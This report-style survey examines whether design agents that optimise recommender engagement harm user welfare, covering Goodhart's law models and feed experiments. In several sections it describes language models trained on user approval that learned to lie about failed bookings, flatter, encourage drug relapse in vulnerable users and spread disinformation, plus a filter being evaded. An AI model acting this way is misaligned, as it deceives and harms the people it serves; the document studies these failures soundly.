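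One of the three satisfaction measures is the number of pages a simulated person views before leaving, which assumes the very point in dispute, that more browsing means more satisfaction. The ratings can also diverge from accuracy. When AlphaEvolve worked on a recommender for electronics, accuracy (NDCG@5) fell by 11%, but both simulators rated the result slightly higher than the original. Either accuracy is a poor guide to satisfaction or the simulators are unreliable, and only tests with real people could show which.

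There is some reason to doubt the simulators. When the team asked its critic to pick a person's real next choice from 20 items, it was right 35% of the time for CDs and 22% for electronics. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, and a simple recommender scored 29% and 22%. A critic that predicts people's choices about as well as a basic recommender may still write useful complaints, but it can't replace a survey. The team leaves tests on live users to future work.

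### Letting statistics choose the direction

In *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), a statistical procedure, rather than the language model, chooses which kind of change to try. It picks from a list written by people, with options such as regularisation, network structure or the length of history the recommendation model uses. The language model then writes the code.

The procedure is Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing trials between options of unknown value. Each direction starts with α = 1 and β = 1. A success adds one to α, and a failure adds one to β. A trial succeeds if it beats the average of the trials run alongside it and does at least as well as the current best model. In each round, the software draws a random number for each direction from a Beta distribution with its α and β, then runs the directions with the highest draws. A direction with four successes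 in five trials has an average draw of 0.71. An untried direction still gets a higher draw about 29% of the time, so the search keeps exploring. If progress stalls, bigger structural changes become available, and the software gives each one several rounds of tuning before evaluating it.

In a test on four Amazon datasets, the full system reached a hit rate of 63.7% on validation data, meaning that the right item was in the model's top ten for that share of people. When the language model chose the directions itself, the hit rate was 58.9%, barely above the 57.4% from choosing them at random. This fits the finding that agents are better at implementing ideas than at coming up with them.

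Ling and colleagues also ran Self-EvolveRec on their own setup, and it did much worse than Kim's team had reported. Kim's team had used it to improve SASRec, a well-known recommender, on all four of their datasets. In Ling's test, which capped computing time, Self-EvolveRec lowered SASRec's average hit rate from 50.4% to 48.2% and used over 30 times as many tokens as RecHarness. Teams usually tune their own system more carefully than a rival's, so neither result shows which is better, and it seems best to wait for an independent comparison.

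Several of the researchers work at Kuaishou, and the team tested one of the agent's models for seven days on 10% of traffic at a large short-video advertising platform. Advertiser value rose by 2.08%, revenue by 0.53% and exposure by 0.56%. If exposure means the number of ads people saw, revenue per ad stayed level and the platform earned more by showing more ads. The paper's ethics statement calls for user safeguards in such experiments, but the results include no measure of how users responded.

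### Models trained to win an audience

In all the work so far, the agent's target was a number computed from logs. Other researchers have trained language models directly on an audience's approval. Their work involves no ranking code, but it is more relevant to the concern about engagement.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played the audience, which consisted of 20 personas from a dialogue dataset. Each persona read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose between them.

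With the first training method, the model learned to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. The second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's written thoughts. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Harmful content | Share before | Share after |
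|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | Populist rhetoric | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
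| | | Encouraging harm | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Encouraging harm | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The abstract presents the results more dramatically, as a "7.5% engagement boost" alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% figure means that Qwen's posts won 57.5% of head-to-head contests, not that engagement rose by 7.5%. The 188.6% figure is the relative increase in disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation, so the two figures come from different models.

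Some of the increases are also very small. The test used 1,024 products, so if the model wrote one pitch for each, misrepresentation rose by only three or four pitches in each sales row, which could easily be chance. The count for Qwen's social media posts rose much more, from about 17 to 49. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from about 80 posts to 57 while it won more contests, which counts against the claim that winning an audience consistently makes models less honest. Still, nine of the ten measures got worse, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

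The false content was often mundane. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

El and Zou checked one result on people. Participants compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share among simulated customers. The simulated audience was therefore a good guide to people's choices, at least for that model and task. The test didn't measure whether buyers were later disappointed.

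The experiment is better evidence about what might be posted to a feed than about how a design agent would change the ranking code. A recommender can't invent a silicone case, because it only selects from what others have made. But the people who make posts compete for places in the feed, and many of them now write with language models. If a design agent makes a ranker better at rewarding engagement, it strengthens their incentive to write whatever gets engagement.

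### Models trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that had already had safety training, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each batch of conversations, they adjusted the chatbot to make highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

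Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played most of the users, with GPT-4o-mini playing those who asked for advice on a risky decision. The team chose four situations in which it expected problems. In one, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users can't see the failure and tend to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admits to it, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had worked. In another, the chatbot learned to agree with users in a therapy-style chat who want to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and who reward it for agreeing.

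The team designed the simulated users to have bad judgement, so the experiment shows how their ratings affect the chatbot's training, but not how many real people would reward such replies. In the most important test, the team made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable" in this way, and described them in the background text as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and gave everyone else sensible advice. The team reports the same result when the background text didn't describe the users as gullible.

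This result is the most relevant to recommenders, which also learn from each person's history and treat people differently. A ranker can learn that certain people watch more when it shows them a certain kind of video, though it can't talk anyone into relapsing. Williams and colleagues note that recommender systems have long been trained in much the same way, on feedback from deployed or simulated users.

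Harm to a small group is hard to see in an average. Suppose 5% of users complain in a normal week, and a new ranking doubles that rate among a vulnerable 2% of users. The overall rate rises from 5% to 5.1%. By the earlier rule of thumb, an A/B test needs about 760,000 people in each group to detect this. YouTube could run a test that large, but many smaller services couldn't. If the people who are harmed don't complain, counting complaints won't reveal the harm, however large the test is.

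The team's safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety training data, even when it made up 75% of the total, did little to change the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A design agent's search could get around a guardrail in a similar way.

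When the team asked trained chatbots to reason before answering, the chatbots usually justified harmful replies as good for the user. YouTube's agent also has to explain each change it proposes, and a reviewer may rely on that explanation. But YouTube's team doesn't retrain the agent's language model on the metrics, so the agent isn't under the same pressure to rationalise. The metrics instead shape the ranking code through many rounds of selection.

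### The GPT-4o update

A version of this problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because of this sycophancy.

OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Its offline tests had looked good, and users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. The company launched the update although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

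This case involved real users, unlike the simulations, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. People also chose the bad reward themselves, with no design agent involved. The launch decision does resemble the systems at YouTube and Meta, in that good offline scores and a good A/B test outweighed a few people's unease. ChatGPT's users noticed the problem within days because they could read the flattery and post it online. A person scrolling a feed sees only the new ranking's videos and can't compare them with what the old ranking would have shown.

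## Theory: what happens when a stand-in for welfare is optimised harder

If OpenAI's diagnosis was right, thumbs-up ratings were a useful sign of a good answer until the company rewarded the model for earning them. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart remarked in a 1975 piece on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, credit the popular version to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

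The saying is too vague to settle much about a feed. It doesn't distinguish between a measure that stops helping and one that starts to do harm, or specify how hard a company can optimise the measure before either happens. Whether and when each happens depends on why engagement and welfare differ.

### Impulse and considered preference

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform that wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they consume. In the model, each user has two minds, one that reacts impulsively to whatever is on the screen and another that has considered preferences about how to spend time. The user's welfare is defined by the second mind's preferences.

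Items arrive one at a time. With probability p, an item appeals to impulse and the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the user stops to think, and leaves if they have had enough. After each item there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. While they do, an item is worth v on average. Once they don't, further items are worth nothing to them. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. This gives

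value of a visit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the term with q covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the term with p covers the overrun. The woman who watches until two in the morning may have been in the overrun since midnight. An overrun makes the session longer and the visit less valuable. Users in the model know they are prone to overruns, so they stay away if they expect a visit to leave them worse off.

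Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", after snacks that people keep eating after they have had enough. The table uses invented numbers, with q = 0.5 and W = 1. In one case every item is worth 3, and in the other an item is worth 3 + 2p, so more moreish content is also better.

| Moreishness p | Session length (items) | Value of a visit, items worth 3 | Value of a visit, items worth 3 + 2p |
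|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 | 0 |

A ranking change that moves p from 0 to 0.5 leaves users a quarter worse off if items are always worth 3, and a quarter better off if moreish items are worth more. Sessions get 50% longer in both cases, so an A/B test on session length can't show whether users are better or worse off.

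Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the company keeps changing p until sessions are as long as possible (0.8 in one case, about 0.88 in the other), users get exactly zero value from a visit. If it moves p slightly further, users quit altogether, even though a long run of earlier tests seemed to show steady progress.

A ranker can change p just by changing the mix of content. In the model, a feed that is half science videos with p = 0.3 and half gossip with p = 0.9 has an overall p of 0.6 and an average overrun of 1.5 items. If the ranker raises the share of gossip to three quarters, p rises to 0.75 and the overrun doubles to 3. Meta's CORAL makes roughly this kind of adjustment when it moves budget between retrieval sources.

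Content can also hold people longer by taking longer to give them what they came for, as a series of lessons does when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, either it is more moreish, or it lasts longer and is worth less per item. They also prove that maximising engagement does little harm if nothing is very moreish and all items have about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, values stay within 0.1 of 3 and the ideal session has two items, their formula caps the loss at about 0.56, compared with a visit worth about 4. A service that carries everything from gossip to surgery lectures is unlikely to meet those conditions.

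An extension of the model covers pages that offer a choice of next videos, such as YouTube's watch page. More options give the user a better chance of finding something good, but also more chances to act on impulse. If each of ten thumbnails has a 5% chance of triggering an impulsive click, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Maximising session length therefore tends to require showing more options than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

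They suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay, since the difference from how long they did stay directly measures the overrun. But they warn against simply minimising regret, because a service that nobody visits causes no regret, and even the best visit in the last column of the table includes one regretted item on average.

The model leaves out dependence between items, changes in taste and the formation of habits. But its main point doesn't depend on those details, and other work has reached a similar conclusion. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), Anwar and Hardt showed in a separate model that a recommender can exploit the gap between what tempts people and what serves their long-term interests.

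### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a different problem, which is that people care about more things than the objective includes. In their example, total utility is the sum of a feed's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of these four values can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers optimise only revenue and engagement quality.

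The table shows an invented path through this example. Revenue and quality rise together while variety and well-being fall together, and no value can go below zero.

| Revenue and quality (each) | Variety and well-being (each) | Objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

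The objective improves in every row. Utility also rises through the third row, because the feed started with very little revenue and quality, but then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that users eventually lose out whichever two of the four the designers optimise.

Their theorem generalises the example. Optimising any fixed objective that omits something people value will eventually push utility below any level one cares to name, under these conditions:

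- The things people value compete for limited resources, and the optimiser keeps going until the objective is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for any level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one of the omitted things can fall far enough.

The result holds for every kind of optimiser, but the last condition limits how far it applies to a feed. In the table nothing can fall below zero, so the damage stops at 14.1. Real users can also delete the app, which limits their losses to some extent. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends up if it never stops, and a company whose launches each gain 0.05% may be far from that point.

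Engagement can also rise without making anything else worse. The trade-off applies only once a feed has used all the attention and space available to it. A feed that wastes half its slots on videos nobody wants can improve on all four counts at once, and some of the agents' better network designs may have done this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold everything outside the objective constant, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. Companies attempt this with guardrail metrics, but only for what they measure. The other is to keep revising the objective to include whatever people would currently gain most from. In the example, the designers should optimise revenue and quality until all four values reach 5, and then stop.

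Revising the objective works only if the optimiser can't move too far between reviews. Wang and colleagues estimate that YouTube's agents run at least ten times as many experiments as its engineers did. If each experiment moves the feed as far as before, people would have to review the objective at least ten times as often to get the same protection.

### Picking the best of many changes

Design agents mainly add more search, which a simple calculation can represent. Each candidate change has one effect on engagement and another on welfare. Across all candidates, both effects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company tries n changes and launches the one with the highest engagement. Then

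expected welfare gain = correlation × expected engagement gain

where the correlation is between the two effects across candidates.

| Changes tried | Expected engagement gain | Welfare gain if correlation is +0.3 | Welfare gain if correlation is −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.46 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.75 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +0.97 | −0.65 |

A design agent finds changes that raise engagement faster than an engineer would, so it does people more good if those changes tend to be slightly good for them, and more harm if they tend to be slightly bad. The engagement figures are the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from its own results which case it is in. Field experiments, covered in the next section, have tried to measure the link between engagement and welfare directly.

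The gains in the table grow slowly because each new record is harder to beat. But companies launch more than one winner. Suppose a company splits 1,000 candidates into 100 batches of ten and launches the best of each batch. If the effects are additive, the expected engagement gain is about 154, compared with 3.24 from launching only the best of all 1,000. Welfare then changes by +46 or −31. By this estimate, a faster search has most of its impact by increasing the number of launches rather than by choosing each one more carefully.

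*Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues from a similar model that optimising an imperfect measure harder doesn't help, and that only a better measure does. Its own formulas don't support the first claim. In them, a fixed share of every gain is genuine, so harder optimisation produces more real improvement as well as more waste.

### Heavy tails

The result of this calculation depends heavily on the bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and study what happens to the goal when someone keeps only the candidates that score highest on the measure.

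If the goal and the discrepancy are independent and both follow bell curves, the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The measure becomes a poor guide to which of the top candidates is best, but they are all good. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case and shows that it doesn't require independence, as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. If the discrepancy varies more than the goal and has a strong enough negative correlation with it, the measure is also negatively correlated with the goal, as in the last column of the table above.

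A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of incomes, produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve does. If the discrepancy has heavy tails and the goal doesn't, the top-scoring candidates mostly have high scores because of an extreme discrepancy. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, stricter selection raises the goal at first, but then the goal falls back to the level of a candidate picked at random.

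The outcome can be worse if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero at every value of the goal but is most erratic where the goal is worst, and selection then drives the goal down without limit. A feed would resemble this if the changes that got people hooked also had the largest effects on watch time.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when the goal is bounded and the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is heavy-tailed. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, one should keep at least about the top half of the candidates. Keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Kuaishou found eight of 95 tested main-feed ideas fit to launch. By the same rule, being that selective would require a correlation of about 0.996, and no measure of engagement is likely to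 track welfare that closely.

Heavy tails would also be a reason for Kuaishou not to make guardrail exceptions for large gains. The largest gains would be the most likely to come from something other than value to users, so they should get more scrutiny.

It is not yet known whether ranking changes have heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the equivalent question for chatbots, which companies often train to earn a high score from a reward model. It proves that if the score's errors have heavy tails, a chatbot can earn an enormous score while its answers are no better than before training, even if it stays very close to its original behaviour. The paper also examines two reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Doing the same for a feed would require data on the welfare effects of many ranking changes,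 which none of the company reports includes.

### Whether the easy gains run out

The calculation also assumes that the correlation stays the same, but it could well fall. Engineers start with changes that are good for everyone, such as removing dead links or no longer showing people videos they have already seen. Once they have made those changes, the remaining ways to raise engagement are more likely to involve a trade-off with welfare. In both models above, utility rises with the measure at first and then falls. A correlation that a company measured in 2020 might therefore be too high for the changes that agents find in 2026.

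*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes an extreme version of this argument. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent with an imperfect objective will cause a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent with limited enough abilities can still improve matters with an imperfect objective. Design agents that adjust one company's ranking code are presumably limited enough to avoid catastrophe, though not necessarily lesser harms.

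The easy gains may not run out, because new videos, users and formats arrive every day and create new mistakes to fix. Companies also change their objectives. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes how YouTube added watch time to clicks as a target in 2012, and reported that clicks fell in the short term but more people kept coming back in the long term. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, although clicks and watch time both measure engagement.

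A company could check for a decline fairly easily. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest testing whether changes that raise engagement also raise survey scores. Repeating that test every few months, with many launches pooled, would show whether the link was weakening.

### Chance wins and small losses

All of this assumes that the company knows the true effect of each change on engagement. In practice it estimates that effect from noisy A/B tests, and running more of them creates two problems.

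The first is false gains. If a hundred changes, about a week's work for YouTube's agents, had no effect, two-sided tests at the usual 5% level would still show gains for about 2.5 of them. The chance of at least one false gain would be 92%. If ten of the hundred changes work and the tests detect eight, the tests will also show gains for about two useless changes, so roughly a fifth of the apparent gains will be false.

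These false winners probably do users little harm, since a change that doesn't affect engagement often has no other effect either. Repeating each successful test, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for NetEase's agent, would cut the expected number of false winners from 2.5 to about 0.06.

Small losses that each pass a guardrail are more dangerous, because they are real and add up. If the guardrail triggers at a 0.05% loss, fifty launches that each reduce users' welfare by 0.03% would all pass, and together reduce it by about 1.5%. Three of Kuaishou's AgentX workers would produce fifty launchable changes in 15 weeks. Three engineers would take four years at the rate in the company's own comparison, which leaves much more time for someone to notice the loss.

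A more sensitive alarm wouldn't solve this. If half of all users say they are satisfied and a launch reduces that share by 0.03%, then by the earlier rule of thumb, detecting the drop would take about 180 million people in each group. Detecting the combined loss of 1.5% would take only about 71,000 in each. This is a strong reason to keep a long-term holdout group of users on the old version.

### Changing the users

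A recommender can also raise its score by changing what people like. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a content recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. They want it to learn people's tastes, but it would score just as well if its recommendations made those tastes easier to predict.

This incentive may be "hidden", meaning that the system does not act on it. For example, a ranking model that learns only from the next click is not rewarded for changing what someone will click next month. The paper warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training procedure can cause the system to start acting on a hidden incentive, and design agents change both.

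Suppose a viewer would watch documentaries for 20 minutes a night and gossip for only 15, but would watch gossip for 30 minutes a night after a month of seeing little else. A model that maximises tonight's watch time would show documentaries, while one that counts future rewards, as YouTube's does, could learn to show gossip. A design agent could also select a recommender that shows gossip, even if no model plans ahead, because the agent keeps whichever version has the higher watch time when the test ends.

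This complicates the case for longer tests. A longer test reveals slow harms if the company measures welfare, but if it measures only watch time, new habits have time to form and the company counts them as a success.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple version. A user has a built-in preference, but what they want at any moment drifts towards the average of what they have already seen. After ten items, the designers' test still gives the built-in preference 83% of the weight, when the true figure is 33%. The researchers drew 100,000 recommendation algorithms at random and found a correlation of 0.8 between the test's scores and users' true satisfaction. But the algorithm with the best test score achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available was 56,539.

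The collapse is dramatic partly because a single perfect recommendation would score 100,000 for satisfaction, so the totals depend on a few near-exact matches. The simulation also counts a user as satisfied when an item matches their altered preference, so it shows the danger of underestimating how much a feed changes people rather than the harm of changing them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but not compelling.

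*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to catch such changes before launch. The method estimates how preferences respond to recommendations, predicts how a new recommender would shift them, and penalises any departure from a set of "safe shifts" during training. In simulations, recommenders with the penalty stayed much closer to those shifts than recommenders without it. But nobody can observe preferences directly, and somebody has to decide which shifts are safe, which is difficult because people may welcome some changes, such as coming to love opera through a feed.

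### The defence that people return to what they value

Companies can reasonably reply to much of this that people go back to what they value and give up what they don't. On this view, a north star metric such as return visits is a fairly good measure of welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, holds that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, though it makes no precise claims about welfare itself. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) builds the idea into a model in which people visit more often when what they get is good enough and drift away otherwise.

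Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives the defence some support, because in it the considered mind decides whether to visit. In one of their examples, people differ in how good their alternatives are, with W spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, q is 0.5, and an item is worth 1 + 0.7p. The figures follow from the formulas above.

| Moreishness p | Share who visit | Session length of visitors | Items per person, counting those who stay away | Average value per person |
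|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.67 | 2.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.00 | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 4.33 | 1.63 | 0.15 |

A company that looks only at its visitors' session length would go to 0.7 and beyond, and lose most of its users. A company that also counts the people who stay away, as zero, would stop near 0.4, where people are almost as well off as they can be. So it matters whether an A/B test averages over everyone assigned to a group or only over those who remain active.

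Even in the model, the defence has limits. The company can infer from a visit that the user expects to get more out of it than from the alternatives, but not how much more. When everyone's alternatives are the same, as in the first table of this section, users keep coming until a visit is worth nothing. If the alternatives get worse, perhaps because rival feeds have become equally hard to stop using, W falls and users tolerate a worse feed.

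Outside the model, people also return out of habit, and *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) gives compulsion and a lack of alternatives as further reasons. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people return about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Satisfaction would produce that pattern, but so would strong habits or a mixture of heavy and light users in which no session influences the next. The paper acknowledges that the finding is observational.

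People can also take months to give up a service they no longer value, so a one-week test would miss most of the departures.

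## Field experiments: whether more engagement leaves users better off

Models can show when engagement and welfare might diverge, but not how often they do. Researchers have tried to find out by changing people's feeds or paying them to stay off a service. None of these experiments tested ranking code written by a design agent, and all the studies of X's feed predate the version the company released in January 2026.

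The results are easy to misread because the studies measure different things. Some measure whether using a service is good for people on average, and others whether ranking by engagement serves them better than another order. A design agent makes small changes to a feed already optimized for engagement, so the relevant question is whether a further small increase in engagement helps users. A service can be good for people overall even if its latest changes made it worse, or bad for them overall even if its latest changes made it better.

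### Posts that people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and reported, for each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

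The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author sounds angry | +0.47 | +0.75 |

An advantage of 0.06 is very small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. Among political tweets, the chronological one would be rated higher about 55% of the time. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so the company had increased that time by showing people tweets they wanted only slightly more, and political tweets they wanted less.

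The engagement feed also made people happier, by 0.12 SD, as well as sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and pleasant feelings should bring people back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support, which suggests that a feed can keep people coming back even while it annoys them.

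The team also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, by keeping the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and its readers were happier. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side than the engagement feed did, but about as much towards the other side. People may want such a feed without being better informed by it, so stated preferences are also an imperfect measure of welfare.

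The simulation chose from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked for engagement. A platform can choose from far more posts, perhaps including civil ones from the other political side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated individual tweets rather than a whole session on Twitter.

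### Seven weeks with X's algorithm on or off

In a larger experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting and stopping the algorithm separately.

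| Effect in SD (P value) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 (0.014) | −0.06 (0.081) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.004) | +0.02 (0.453) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (0.344) | +0.01 (0.632) |

Neither switch had a statistically significant effect on well-being, but the estimate for switching the algorithm off is more precise. The P values imply that switching it on could have lowered well-being by as much as 0.10 SD or raised it by about 0.04. That range includes a harm larger than the average benefit of quitting Facebook, described below. For switching it off, the range runs from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.03. People used to X's algorithm therefore gained very little, if anything, from seven weeks without it.

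The political result shows that a ranking can change its users in a way that lasts after they stop using it. People who started using the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those accounts in a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This doesn't measure welfare, since people can be glad they changed their minds.

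Switching the algorithm off may have changed so little because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the two groups may also differ in ways they couldn't measure, because people had to deliberately choose the chronological feed. If the first explanation is right, a company can't learn how a ranking has affected people by turning it off, and returning to an old ranking won't fully restore its effects.

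The best-known experiment on Facebook and Instagram tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the default feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 American election and measured their attitudes for up to three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and were less active, but the experiment detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources didn't change political attitudes either.

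These results are evidence against the claim that Meta's ranking was polarising its users during those months. They are weak evidence about welfare, because a feed can waste people's time without changing their politics. The chronological feed is a convenient baseline for an experiment, but there is no particular reason to think it is good for people. Users who had it saw more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, although they saw less uncivil content on Facebook.

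All these experiments also changed one person's feed at a time. As Milli and colleagues point out, ranking by engagement encourages people to write posts that get engagement, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds therefore misses any harm or benefit common to both.

### Which kind of engagement

"Engagement" covers many actions, and some match what people care about better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants said how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model labelled the values expressed in the posts available to each person. The researchers then checked which posts X's ranking favoured.

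The accounts people followed mostly matched their values, with a rank correlation of +0.30. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of values were in the same order, and −1 that they were in reverse order.) But when X ranked posts from those accounts, the values it favoured had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The table splits the results by party.

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
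|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favours | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the person likes | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the person reposts | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the person replies to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Likes and reposts track people's values moderately well, but replies hardly do. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to argue, and that X's ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. But the weights X published in August 2026 count one reply as much as ten likes. With that weighting, replies would make up about 42% of the total score if all the other actions were likes.

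The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers observed 961 engagement events from 149 people, so the results for replies are probably based on only about 65 replies. The study was also an audit rather than an experiment, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs direct testing. In a replication, the ranking's correlation with Republicans' values was slightly positive. A mismatch in values also isn't always bad for the user, since someone can care deeply about kindness and still open X to read about security policy.

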